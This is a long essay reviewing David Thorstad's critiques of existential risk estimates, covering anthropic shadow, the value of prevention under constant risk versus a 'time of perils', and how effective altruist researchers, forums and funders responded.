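Ord uses humanity's long survival to show that natural risks are low. Some researchers think this record makes the world look safer than it is, because nobody would be here to notice if a catastrophe had wiped everyone out. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the catastrophes that no survivor could find in their own past.

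Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, give the example of a volcanic eruption with a 50 percent chance of happening in a certain period and a 10 percent chance of leaving survivors. People are still around in 55 percent of cases, 50 percent without an eruption and 5 percent with one. Only 1 in 11 of these cases includes an eruption, so survivors who took that frequency as the risk would underestimate it 5.5-fold. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

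In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) make a similar argument about cosmic disasters. If intelligent life takes billions of years to evolve, any observers will find that their planet has survived that long, no matter how often such disasters destroy other planets.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a GPI working paper, argues that there is no such bias. Survivors do tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would lead one to expect. But surviving for so long is itself evidence that the rate is low, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out. Suppose there have been k eruptions in n generations, each eruption had a chance q of sparing humanity, and the chance of an eruption in each generation is p. The probability of this history is proportional to

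p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) × q^k

The term q^k does not depend on p, so it does not affect comparisons between values of p. Ten eruptions in 100 generations support a rate of about 10 percent whether the eruptions were harmless or would usually have killed everyone. Ćirković and colleagues use a formula of the same form when they extend their model to several disasters.

Thomas compares this with a man who tosses a coin to find out how often it lands heads, while his dog sometimes barks at heads. Once the man has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence. The eruptions are like the heads, and a fatal eruption is like a bark. One might object that the man would still exist if the dog barked, whereas an observer on Earth would not survive a fatal eruption. Thomas therefore imagines a Martian who studies the same eruptions and would exist whatever happened on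 Earth. He argues that she and the observer on Earth should reach the same estimate.

Ćirković and colleagues could point out that a fisherman whose net has six-inch holes learns little about small fish from catching only large ones. Thomas replies that this depends on why he has that net. If someone designed it to catch every fish in the pond, its big holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, humanity's survival is evidence about the risks it has faced, even though nobody could have observed the alternative.

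Rose (2024) shared the paper *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* in a forum post with the same title and found it persuasive. A commenter, Trammell, gave a simpler example, in which the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 10. After one year of survival, the probability that it is 1 in 2 should fall to 36 percent. A year without rain would have the same effect on two similar theories about rain. Lukas Finnveden found that adding a second planet could change the answer slightly, to about 38.5 percent on one theory of how to reason about one's own existence. He and Trammell agreed that a real anthropic shadow would require an unusual view about which observers we should compare ourselves with. Crisford (2022) had also argued against the effect in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, though he called himself extremely uncertain.

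Thomas's argument strengthens Ord's case that natural risks are low, but it does little to settle the dispute about new technology. If humanity had faced Ord's total risk of 1 in 6 per century since the first atomic bomb in 1945, it would have had an 86 percent chance of surviving until 2026. Its survival is therefore only slight evidence against a risk that high, and even weaker evidence about AI systems and pathogens that don't exist yet.

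### The cost of avoiding a single number

A range can show how uncertain an estimate is. Ord's margin of error for engineered pandemics runs from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. The official with $1 billion to spend only needs to know whether the risk is above 1 in 4,000, so if she trusts Ord, the range is as useful to her as a single number. If Thorstad persuades her that the risk could be as low as 1 in a million, she can no longer use the range to decide.

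She could still average the possibilities, but she would have to decide how much credence each deserves, and Thorstad and Ord would disagree about that. Some philosophers prefer imprecise credences, which represent a person's beliefs by a set of probabilities without weighting them. On one common rule, she should prefer the programme only if every probability in the set favours it. If the set runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 30, she has no reason to prefer either choice. Making the programme $1 million cheaper wouldn't change that, though it would decide the matter if she had a single credence of exactly 1 in 4,000.

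Anthony DiGiovanni used this feature of imprecise credences against Chappell. Some philosophers think we are clueless about the long-term effects of our actions. Chappell argued that we can ignore this possibility when deciding what to do, because it favours no action, while any credence in more optimistic views favours the actions that seem good. DiGiovanni thinks this argument may work for precise credences but not for imprecise ones. Suppose being clueless means that the expected value of an action lies anywhere between −100 and 100, and a more optimistic view puts it at 10. If we give each view half our credence, the expected value lies anywhere between −45 and 55, which still doesn't favour the action.

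Chappell has objected elsewhere that arguments for cluelessness rest on principles that would rule out nearly every contestable belief, including all of philosophy. For example, he thinks it reasonable to believe that, over the whole of history, there will be more objects shaped like paperclips because somebody invented the paperclip. This is a good reply to people who claim to be clueless about everything, but someone could assign a very wide range of probabilities to AI risk and a narrow one to the claim about paperclips.

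Thorstad mostly declines to give probabilities in his academic papers. Chappell thinks that refusing to quantify a risk effectively gives it no weight. But a government can improve indoor air to prevent ordinary infections, and gain some protection from an engineered pandemic, without estimating the chance of extinction. *How to think about an uncertain future* looks at how people in other fields make decisions, and argues that expected value calculations are often the wrong tool when uncertainty is high. Still, someone who has to choose between the $1 billion programme and saving 200,000 people can't avoid comparing them.

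That comparison also depends on what she thinks extinction would destroy. If she counts 10^30 future lives as well as the 8 billion people alive today, the programme is worthwhile even if the risk is only 2 in a trillion trillion, and hardly anyone could be confident that the risk is lower. She would need a reason to doubt that the programme would secure so many lives in order to reject it.

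## Why a higher risk can make prevention worth less

Thorstad gives the official a reason to doubt that her programme would secure 10^30 lives, and it holds even if every probability in Ord's table is right. Preventing a catastrophe this century leads to a long future only if humanity also survives the centuries that follow. If the risk is high and stays high, another catastrophe will soon end humanity.

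In "Exaggerating the risks", Thorstad argues that people overstate existential risk. In *High risk, low reward* (2023) and *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), he accepts the high estimates for the sake of argument and argues that people still overstate the value of reducing the risk.

### Constant risk

He starts from a model that Thorstad credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Let v be the value of a century of human life, and r the chance that humanity dies out in any given century. Both stay the same for ever, and extinction is the only kind of existential catastrophe. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)^2, and so on. If a century counts only when humanity gets to the end of it, the expected value of the future is

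v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + ... = v(1 − r)/r

With r at Ord's 1 in 6, the future is worth 5v. At 1 in 1,000 it is worth 999v.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, or v/r in total. The gain is therefore fr × v/r, or fv.

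Removing all of this century's risk gains v, the value of one extra century, whether the risk was 1 in 6 or 1 in 1,000. A higher risk means there is more to remove, but it also shortens the expected future by the same proportion.

High risk estimates make prevention worth even less if an action removes a fixed number of percentage points. Removing one percentage point gains 0.06v when the risk is 1 in 6 but 0.5v when it is 2 percent. The title of Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) is a little misleading, because Thorstad argues that optimism makes prevention more valuable, not easier.

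A gain of 0.01v is still large. If 10 billion people are alive throughout a century, that century contains 10^12 life-years, so cutting the total risk by 1 percent is worth 10 billion life-years. At $100 per life-year, Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities, that would justify spending $1 trillion. He accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost for the sake of people alive today. He disputes the thesis that the best such work has astronomical value, far beyond anything that fighting poverty could achieve. In this model, lowering the risk by one part in a trillion gains only one life-year.

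The gain is larger if later centuries are better than this one. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10 percent cut in a risk of 20 percent is worth 0.5v. If it grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5v. With cubic growth, which might happen if humanity spread through space in all directions at a steady speed, the cut is worth about 60v. That is a large gain, but Thorstad doubts that such growth would start soon and continue. In all these versions, the same relative cut is worth more when the risk is lower. With cubic growth and a risk of 0.2 percent, it is worth 75 million v.

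### A short time of perils

The model changes completely if humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils" and the risk will soon fall permanently.

Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 10,000 in every century after it. A 1 percent relative cut in this century's risk lowers it by 1 in 600. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last 10,000 centuries, counting this one, so the cut gains 10,000v/600, or about 16.7v. That is nearly 1,700 times the 0.01v that the same cut gained under constant risk.

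If the high risk lasts for N centuries, the gain is

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × S

where S is the value of the safe future that follows. The first part can never exceed v, so an astronomical value has to come from the second. The factor (1 − r)^(N − 1) is the chance of getting through the rest of the dangerous period, and it shrinks quickly as N grows.

| How long the risk stays at 1 in 6 | Gain from a 1% cut now if later risk is 1 in 100 | If later risk is 1 in 1,000 | If later risk is 1 in 10,000 |
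| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 century | 0.17v | 1.7v | 16.7v |
| 5 centuries | 0.09v | 0.81v | 8.0v |
| 20 centuries | 0.015v | 0.06v | 0.53v |
| 50 centuries | 0.01v | 0.01v | 0.012v |

Thorstad illustrates this with two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day. The first faces it only this weekend and has a long life ahead if they survive. They have a 64 percent chance of reaching Monday and should do a great deal to lower the risk. The second faces it for a year, has about a 4 in 10^36 chance of surviving, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

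If the time of perils is short, however, a high estimate of the present risk can help the case for prevention. If the danger ends with this century, the value of a relative cut rises in proportion to r, the risk per century. If it lasts N centuries, the value is proportional to r(1 − r)^(N − 1), which is largest when r is 1/N. For a danger lasting five centuries, that is 20 percent per century, the figure Thorstad uses to represent pessimism. A higher risk makes a relative cut worth less only when the danger will last longer than about 1/r centuries, so his conclusion that pessimism weakens the case for prevention depends on how long the danger will last.

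### Will the risk fall?

The risk has to fall by a factor of nearly 1,700 to get from 1 in 6 to 1 in 10,000. People who think the present risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will probably be more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise. They need a separate argument that it will fall, and *High risk, low reward* examines three such arguments.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares it to an adolescent who may acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither of them explains why this should happen soon or how it would lower the risk by so much. On unity, he argues that if a country with 5 percent of the world's people joined a world government, that government would answer to 20 times as many people as the country's own did, so it should consider existential risk at most 20 times as important.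 This is well short of 1,700. But the calculation assumes that unity works only by making governments care about more people. Unity could also end the rivalry that leads states to build dangerous weapons or rush the development of AI, and nobody knows how much of the risk would disappear with it. Thorstad argues more convincingly that voters may reject a government much more patient than they are.

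Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, argued in a 2020 GPI working paper that as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more of their income on safety. In his model, existential risk is proportional to C^ε × H^(−β), where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects the risk. If ε and β are equal, doubling both outputs leaves the risk unchanged, so society has to move workers and research into safety to reduce it. He proves that under a range of conditions, an optimal society would do this fast enough to push the risk towards zero.

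Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he has several doubts. The model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas Ord and others mainly fear technology, which improves both consumer goods and safety. Safety research can also be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it, and Ord thinks developing one would be a bad idea. Finally, real societies don't allocate resources optimally. Each country gains from safety that others pay for, and elections reward quick results. The last doubt seems the most serious, since longtermists themselves complain that the world spends far too little on preventing catastrophe.

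The remaining argument is that settling space would lower the risk. A colony on another planet would protect against asteroids, which are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only about 1 in 10,000 this century. A few colonists on Mars would hardly stop an AI that had taken control of the Earth, and people could carry a pathogen there. Settlements light years apart would be safer, but they would take many millennia to build, and after 50 centuries at a risk of 1 in 6 per century, almost none of the expected gain would be left.

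These objections show that nobody has given a good argument for a steep fall, but one could still happen. Thorstad's later description of the hypothesis as not well supported therefore fits his arguments better than "probably false", particularly as he leaves out the possibility that AI will end the danger. He says this possibility is too complicated to discuss in a paper, and in a forum post from August 2022 he limits his conclusion to arguments that do not appeal to AI.

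### Three mistakes

The paper on mistakes applies the same reasoning to published calculations. Its working-paper version gives the figures.

Bostrom imagines a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which would allow 10^16 future lives. He concludes that lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million is worth 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that this uses the cumulative risk over the whole billion years, not the risk in each period. A constant risk could be no higher than about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6) for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long. Ord's estimate for this century is about 90,000 times as high.

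When Thorstad shared the paper on the forum, Ord replied in the comments that Bostrom's intervention only has to get humanity safely to a time when this fall in risk may have happened for other reasons. He said even a 1 in a million chance of such a fall would be enough. Very low risks do occur, since the relatives of the nautilus, a shelled sea creature, have survived for about 500 million years.

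Ord is right about what the intervention has to do, but 1 in a million is too low for this example. It reduces the 10^16 lives to an expected 10^10, so Bostrom's cut in risk is worth 100 lives instead of 100 million. Ord says his own best guess is much higher. Without a higher probability, the argument works only with the far larger populations that Bostrom deliberately left out of this scenario.

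The second mistake is to ignore background risk, the danger from everything an intervention doesn't affect. Millett and Snyder-Beattie imagine spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1 percent, with 10 billion people living for a million years if no biological catastrophe occurs. Their power-law estimates give a cost of $18 to $50 per life-year. Thorstad calculates that if humanity faces a total risk of 20 percent in every century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, even if the spending lowers biological risk in all future centuries. If it lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000.

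Ord answered that a million years is the lifespan of a typical species, so the calculation already allows for some background risk, about 1 in 10,000 per century. He added that a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would by itself justify an estimate of more than a million years. He thought it was more contentious to assume that the risk stays high. Another commenter asked why, and called this the central point of disagreement.

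Thorstad's figures also depend on how much of the total risk is biological. In the constant-risk model, a 1 percent cut in this century's biological risk is worth 0.01v multiplied by that share. Under the power-law estimates, the share is less than 1 in 1,000. Ord puts biological risk at 1 in 30 and total risk at 1 in 6, so on his figures the share is a fifth. The $250 billion would then buy life-years at about $125 each, close to the charity benchmark, even without a time of perils. If Ord's estimates are right, the programme is a reasonable use of money even with the background risk included. Thorstad's case against it therefore still depends on his other claim, that the biological estimate is too high.

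The third mistake concerns population dynamics. MacAskill represents future people with five million stick figures, each standing for 10 billion people. The total is roughly how many people the Earth could support over 500 million years. Demographers instead ask how many children people will have. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, or two to three stick figures, before accounting for any existential risk.

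Smaller disasters then matter more by comparison. In a chapter of a book Thorstad edited with Greaves and Jacob Barrett, the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden question whether preventing extinction is uniquely cost-effective. By Thorstad's account, they argue that a war or famine in the coming decades could reduce the number of future people by 1% to 10% as much as extinction would.

If the Earth's resources limit the population, a war that kills a tenth of humanity causes only a temporary loss, because the survivors have room for larger families. If couples in every generation instead have a fixed number of children, each later generation is also a tenth smaller. Preventing the war then saves a tenth of all future lives, so it is worth a tenth as much as preventing extinction. Raising the birth rate could be worth even more. Thorstad adds that programming digital minds to multiply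 might have the largest effect of all, and he leaves readers to decide what to make of that.

Ord doubts that adding a permanent population decline to the list of scenarios would change the expected value much. He is right if the larger scenarios still have a reasonable probability. A 1 percent chance of MacAskill's five million stick figures is worth 50,000 figures in expectation, so the difference between two figures and three is irrelevant. Anyone who relies on this argument is betting that present trends in birth rates will reverse.

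Ord also disliked the word "mistakes", which he found a bit insulting to Thorstad's peers. Thorstad's title alludes to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who had criticised errors in moral reasoning, whereas Thorstad accepts the moral reasoning and changes the assumptions about risk and population. Ord's objection seems right. He had also made the central point in *The Precipice*, observing that people wrongly treat a low estimate of risk as an argument against working on it. But an assumption that can change a result a thousandfold should be stated and defended, whether or not leaving it out is a mistake.

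### AI and a small chance of lasting safety

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues that if humanity develops very advanced AI, there is a non-trivial chance that it will practically eliminate the risk of extinction for billions of years. Thorstad sets this argument aside. Bostrom had earlier suggested that AI might put civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage every other danger.

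Even if the danger from AI disappears once people learn to build safe systems, Ord's other risks would still come to about 1 in 14 per century if they stayed the same. A 1 percent cut in this century's total risk would then gain only about 0.02v. For the value to be astronomical, AI would also have to protect people from engineered pandemics and whatever else they invent. Anyone who thinks AI could disempower all of humanity must think it extremely capable, and can't easily rule out that it could provide this protection. However, the protection would have to stop every attack for thousands of centuries. Thorstad doubts that AI will become so capable, so he can consistently doubt both that it could disempower humanity and that it could provide such protection.

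Bentham's Bulldog argues that preventing a catastrophe can be worth a great deal even if lasting safety is unlikely to follow. He supposes a 10 percent chance that near-perfect safety is possible, and a 10 percent chance that humanity, after avoiding one catastrophe, would reach it before another killed everyone. Prevention is then worth a hundredth of what it would be if safety were certain to follow. With numbers like 10^30 at stake, this makes little difference. Even after several such discounts, he calculates that lowering the risk by one in a billion would save 10^15 lives in expectation.

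If we give 99 percent credence to a constant risk of 1 in 6 and 1 percent to a fall to 1 in 10,000 after this century, the 1 percent cut is worth about 0.18v. That is 18 times its value under constant risk alone, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely model. If the risk instead falls to 1 in a million in that model, still with 1 percent credence, the cut is worth about 17v. But if our credence in this steeper fall is only 1 in a million, the possibility adds less than 0.002v to the value of the cut. So this reply, like Chappell's, works only if a steep and lasting fall in risk deserves more than a tiny credence.

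Bentham's Bulldog also argues that the future wouldn't have to be long to be valuable. A civilization that destroyed itself after 10,000 years might first create enormous numbers of happy digital minds. This reply doesn't depend on the time of perils hypothesis, but it needs evidence that such minds are possible and that people would want to create them.

A commenter on the post, mhendric, accepted that these replies might succeed but thought they added a requirement to the case for longtermism. Besides a dangerous technology and a large future population, which had seemed to be enough, the case would also need a technology that can remove all the other risks. The commenter expected many people, including funders, to find this version much less attractive.

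Thorstad does not dispute the use of expected value, but Ord suggested that he might do better to question it. Ord wrote that the estimates may be about right as averages, but that much of the average comes from a few extremely long futures, and people might reasonably hesitate to base decisions on those futures.

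## How effective altruist researchers responded

Ord wrote these comments about a paper that mostly criticises other people's calculations. He doesn't seem to have publicly answered Thorstad about Ord's own figures for climate change and pandemics, and most of the replies on those subjects came from forum users. A funder also paid for critical reviews, contest judges awarded prizes, and readers copied Thorstad's blog posts to the forum.

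### Reviews and prizes

Open Philanthropy collected criticism of Carlsmith's report before Thorstad started his blog. Its spreadsheet of twelve reviews lists each reviewer's probabilities and main objections. Seven reviewers gave a lower total probability than Carlsmith's 5 percent, and five gave a higher one. Thorstad's objection to the case for instrumental convergence began in one of these reviews, which Open Philanthropy had requested. In 2024, about three years after the draft of his report, Carlsmith credited Thorstad and other critics with similar objections.

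In June 2022, *Announcing a contest* (Lizka, finm and jtm, 2022) invited criticism of work in effective altruism, with $100,000 in planned prizes. The contest attracted 341 entries, and 31 of them shared $120,000. Thorstad's forum post on the time of perils won $1,000 as one of 20 honourable mentions, while the top prizes were worth $20,000 or more. He has written of winning "prizes" for his posts, but this is the only one listed in the contest's results.

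The judges liked Thorstad's concrete model of the value of the future but complained that he hardly engaged with the reasons for or against its assumptions. They thought the top comment on the post did this so well that they gave the commenter $1,000 too. In the post, Thorstad examined two arguments that the risk will fall and noted that he had left out a possible third, based on wisdom. His 2023 paper covers all three.

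A judge can find a criticism useful and still think it mistaken. Some honourable mentions had scores from only two judges, and the organisers warned readers not to treat them as strong endorsements. In the post *What I learned from the criticism contest*, a judge who read 170 entries praised dozens of new points but complained that most people make the same ones, some dating from 2011. The judge also thought academics were "stuck in 2015", but recognised that the repetition could mean that effective altruists don't respond to their critics, or that the critics don't read what effective altruists have already written.

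Open Philanthropy ran another contest in 2023, for essays on AI. It gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the XPT, the tournament in which superforecasters gave low estimates of extinction risk. Open Philanthropy called the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. Someone from Open Philanthropy explained on the forum that the winning entries hadn't changed the judges' views much, and that the winners were more sceptical than the judges because the judges had looked for the best challenges. An upset reader replied that the announcement should have said the judges' views hadn't changed much, because it made Open Philanthropy look less worried about AI just when the danger was most urgent.

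### Cross-posts, summaries and citations

Thorstad posted little on the forum, so its readers mostly saw his blog posts when other people shared them. Jamie Harris told Thorstad that he checked the forum regularly but followed no personal blogs. Eevee shared the first part of Thorstad's series on mistakes in calculating the value of prevention and his post on Aum Shinrikyo, which appears there as *Epistemics part 2 examples*. By late 2025, an account called "Unofficial Reflective Altruism Cross-Poster" was sharing posts from the blog, with a note that it was not affiliated with Thorstad.

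Nick Anyos, who hosts a podcast of critical interviews about effective altruism, interviewed David Thorstad and announced the episode in *Podcast interview with David Thorstad on existential risk*. Matthew Rendall published a critique of Thorstad's argument about space settlement.

| Forum post | Posted by | Date | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The time of perils | Thorstad | August 2022 | 177 |
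| Update on the blog | Thorstad | May 2023 | 165 |
| Podcast interview | Anyos | June 2023 | 38 |
| Mistakes about the value of prevention, Part 1 | Eevee | July 2023 | 74 |
| Ord on biological risk | Grilo | December 2023 | 57 |
| Critique of Thorstad on space settlement | Rendall | April 2024 | 40 |
| Reply to Thorstad on the value of prevention | Bentham's Bulldog | December 2025 | 7 |
| The nontrivial probability gambit | Unofficial account | December 2025 | 34 |

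The time of perils post drew 67 comments, Rendall's critique ten and the podcast announcement none. For comparison, MacAskill's 2019 post on whether we live at the most influential time in history had 204 points and 147 comments. Thorstad's scores fall over time, but that doesn't show that readers lost interest. He wrote the two highest-scoring posts for the forum himself, one as a contest entry and the other as a guide to the whole blog. Most of the others are single instalments of long series.

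The scores show that readers approved of a post, but not that it persuaded them. The most popular comment under Eevee's cross-post, in which Joe Benton objects that risk may be high for only a short time, has 52 points, against 74 for the post. Byrnes's objection to Thorstad on pandemics has 35 points, against 57 for the post. Some people may have voted for both a post and the objection to it. Zachary Brown's comment under Eevee's cross-post is better evidence of persuasion than any score, because he wrote that the post had persuaded him that the case for reducing existential risk was less robust than he had thought.

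The forum also carries summaries of GPI working papers. *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* sets out Thorstad's argument and directs readers to his blog for more, and *Summary: High risk, low reward* covers the earlier paper. The forum's reference entry on the subject, *Time of perils*, lists his post among related ones, but the only arguments it gives are seven reasons from the researcher Carl Shulman for expecting the risk to fall close to zero within a few centuries. The entry was last edited in October 2022, seven weeks after Thorstad's post.

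The academic philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) review the main arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe in *Artificial Intelligence*. They report that some people expect human extinction by default, while others, such as Carlsmith, think a catastrophe is unlikely but worth taking seriously. They also cite two of Thorstad's works for the view that the risk may be even smaller. Bales and colleagues don't defend a high estimate, and they advise readers to treat the arguments as aiming to show that a catastrophe is plausible. Carlsmith's footnote citing Thorstad is therefore more significant, since he does defend a high estimate and had to qualify his own report to write it.

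### Who answered which critique

| Critique | Who answered | Where | Were they the author criticised? | What they granted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate | Two readers | Comments on Thorstad's blog announcement | No | One agreed that people had treated Ord's guess as authoritative |
| Biology | Byrnes, JWS, Grilo and others | Forum comments | No | JWS: Aum Shinrikyo did not seek extinction. Grilo: Ord's figure is ad hoc |
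| AI power-seeking | Carlsmith | A 2024 essay and the comments on it | Yes | His report moved too quickly from goals to takeover |
| Self-improvement | No direct reply known, but Bales and colleagues cite his doubts about AI risk | A review article | No | There is little consensus on how likely an AI catastrophe is |
| Value of prevention | Ord, Benton, Bentham's Bulldog, Chappell and others | Forum posts and comments | Chappell, and Ord in part | Ord: much of the value depends on a few extremely long futures |

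Halstead's report supplies most of Thorstad's evidence, but it doesn't belong in the climate row because it wasn't a response to Thorstad's blog. The blog began in December 2022, and Halstead says in *Climate change and longtermism*, the post announcing the report, that he had been working on the report since 2021. Ord's later update on climate was based on new research.

Carlsmith and Chappell are the clearest examples of researchers who answered criticism of their own work. Ord is a partial example, because Thorstad's work on the value of prevention discusses Ord's arguments as well as Bostrom's. Bostrom, Millett and Snyder-Beattie don't appear to have replied in public. Only third parties answered the critiques about climate and biology.

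Only Ord could explain the unwritten judgement behind his 1 in 30 estimate. Readers such as Byrnes could show that an objection was weak, but they couldn't supply that judgement for him. Carlsmith had already published the steps behind his estimate, so he could say which ones he still accepted and rework the weak one.

Some of the third parties did address the evidence. ClimateDoc counted the experts behind Thorstad's claim about expert opinion, and JWS objected to his selective use of the XPT. In the comments on the time of perils post, one reader argued that a lasting fall in risk was no more surprising than the alternatives. Another replied that risk might rise and fall repeatedly. The first reader admitted that overlooking this had been "a pretty large mistake", but still thought nobody could be nearly certain on such general grounds. The two discussed Thorstad's assumptions in more detail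 than most published replies do.

Other responses were about how the argument should proceed. Ord disliked the word "mistakes", and Chappell objected to Thorstad's view of who bears the burden of proof. Both also addressed the substance. Ord disputed Thorstad's assumptions about future risk, and in the comments on *Epistemics (Part 10)* Chappell pointed to Shulman's reasons as a plausible case that humanity will become safe if it survives the next few centuries. Thorstad had asked for direct arguments of this kind, and Shulman had already given at least some of them in brief in September 2022.

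In his comment, Benton mentioned space settlement and advanced AI as ways risk might fall, but he mostly argued that a very low probability is hard to justify when the future is so uncertain. Thorstad didn't reply to him directly, perhaps because another reader, Gideon Futerman, had already referred Benton to the paper on the time of perils.

Ord's silence about pandemics is no better evidence that he had no answer than Thorstad's silence there. Authors may be busy, may never have seen a post on someone else's blog, or may think their book already says enough. Biosecurity researchers may also have kept quiet because they thought a full answer would be dangerous. Some replies were private. Thorstad thanks Ord and Shulman for comments on his time of perils work, so Ord had given him feedback before the public discussion began.

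### How each side describes the exchange

In his 2023 update, Thorstad said that most of his readers were effective altruists, often very engaged ones, and that he valued their opinions. He had worried that his posts would be too demanding, but the lighter ones drew fewer readers, which he thought was to his audience's credit. He replied to all nine readers who started a discussion beneath the update.

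Thorstad had been just as friendly in the comments on the time of perils post. One commenter proposed a bet at odds of 2,000 to 1 on whether he would change his mind. In a long reply to another, Thorstad called the objections "really good points". He promised to acknowledge anyone whose comments materially changed the published paper, and offered them beer if the forum's rules allowed it.

Thorstad partly blamed academia for the shortage of good criticism. He thought philosophers gain more prestige by writing about feminism or Marxism than about what either implies for effective altruism, and few will spend years learning about the movement before criticizing it. He found this frustrating because effective altruists "genuinely want to know". But they seldom have years to study an outside field either, so he wasn't sure how to solve the problem.

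Thorstad complains that he gets the wrong kind of answer, or none, as with the details of the biological threat. Under Eevee's cross-post, Dan Keys proposed a model with a dangerous period followed by some chance of long-term survival. Thorstad conceded that a more general version of his own calculation would have been more interesting, but added that effective altruists are sometimes too quick to produce models and assign probabilities to them. He wrote that "assignments of probability are not arguments". He made the same complaint at greater length in December 2025, which suggests that three years of friendly discussion hadn't produced much of what he wanted.

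Effective altruists often describe him as better than other critics. Bentham's Bulldog calls him "one of the more interesting critics of effective altruism" and finds his objections consistently thoughtful. In comments on the 2023 update, titotal admired his patience, and mhendric said he engaged with the ideas in good faith and was willing to be cutting. Jason, who appreciated the blog even when he disagreed with it, offered to share the cost of making technical criticism accessible to ordinary readers. Grilo wrote that the series on exaggerated risks had helped him learn that estimates can be too high by orders of magnitude.

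People who dislike a blog are less likely to comment on an update about it, so this praise is a poor guide to opinion in the movement. Some of it may also reflect how much Thorstad and his readers already agree. When he recommended a collection of essays by activists and scholars with very different starting points, mhendric replied that the half they had read was "very low quality". Noah Scales, by contrast, thought Thorstad stayed so close to the movement's views on climate that the blog's original title, *Ineffective Altruism*, misdescribed it.

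Several readers respectfully disagreed with Thorstad. JWS called himself a big fan before asking Thorstad for evidence that most experts were sceptical. Mathers had some sympathy for the claim that people should stop trusting estimates of the value of prevention if critics keep finding ways the estimates could be wildly wrong. But Mathers was much less confident than Thorstad that very low future risk is an extreme assumption.

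Chappell gives the least favourable account. In the comments on *Epistemics (Part 10)*, he accuses Thorstad of "stacking the deck" and says it would be healthier for both sides to step back to more neutral ground.

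## What the case shows about critics inside funded institutes

Thorstad wasn't working in a neutral setting when he started, since GPI's donors acted on the estimates he was criticising. Some people will take his work there as a sign that the movement welcomes criticism, while others will think it tolerates criticism without changing much.

### Who paid for GPI

Open Philanthropy lists six awards to GPI, totaling about $17.6 million. The funder announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving 2025).

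| Award | Amount | What the money was for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2018 (increased in 2019) | $3,112,969 | Three early-career fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars |
| April 2020 | $3,298,715 | More early-career fellows in philosophy or economics |
| June 2021 | $3,333,997 | General support over four years |
| August 2022 | $2,296,001 | General support over two years |
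| February 2023 | $2,506,291 | Operating costs |
| October 2023 | $3,078,461 | Operating costs |

According to EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*, GPI started with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private philanthropists.

Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for funding GPI changed over time. Its *Global Priorities Institute* explains the 2018 grant by an interest in supporting effective altruism. In 2021 Open Philanthropy wanted more people to research humanity's long-run future, and from 2022 it counted GPI as part of its work on global catastrophic risks. In none of these reasons did Open Philanthropy request criticism, although a critic of longtermism also does research on the long-run future.

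### The terms on which Thorstad wrote

Open Philanthropy made the 2020 grant so that GPI could hire "early-career, non-tenured research fellows". Thorstad arrived that autumn, one of four new postdocs named in GPI's *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022*. The grant may therefore have paid part of his salary. A fixed-term fellow has to find another job within a few years and can't count on getting one from the employer he has criticised.

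GPI had chosen longtermism as its initial research focus but didn't require Thorstad to support it. In a 2021 working paper, *The scope of longtermism*, he argued that the long-term future determines what we should do in fewer situations than people suppose. GPI included the paper in the update it posted for effective altruists.

When he launched his blog the next year, he said he was writing "in my personal capacity" and that many of his views diverged strongly from those of some colleagues. This disclaimer separated the institute from some of his sharpest claims, but academics often add such disclaimers, and it isn't evidence that anyone at GPI objected. GPI published his papers on the value of preventing extinction, on runaway self-improvement and on the power-seeking theorems, while he made his case against Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics on the blog.

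GPI also trusted him to edit a book, *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), with Greaves, who defends longtermism, and Jacob Barrett, who joined GPI the same autumn he did. The planned book had 33 chapters, 29 of them by people outside GPI. It includes Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism and Alexandrie and Eden's sceptical chapter on preventing extinction. Editors have some say over which arguments readers see, so this went further than tolerating a colleague's blog.

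### A funder that paid for its own critic

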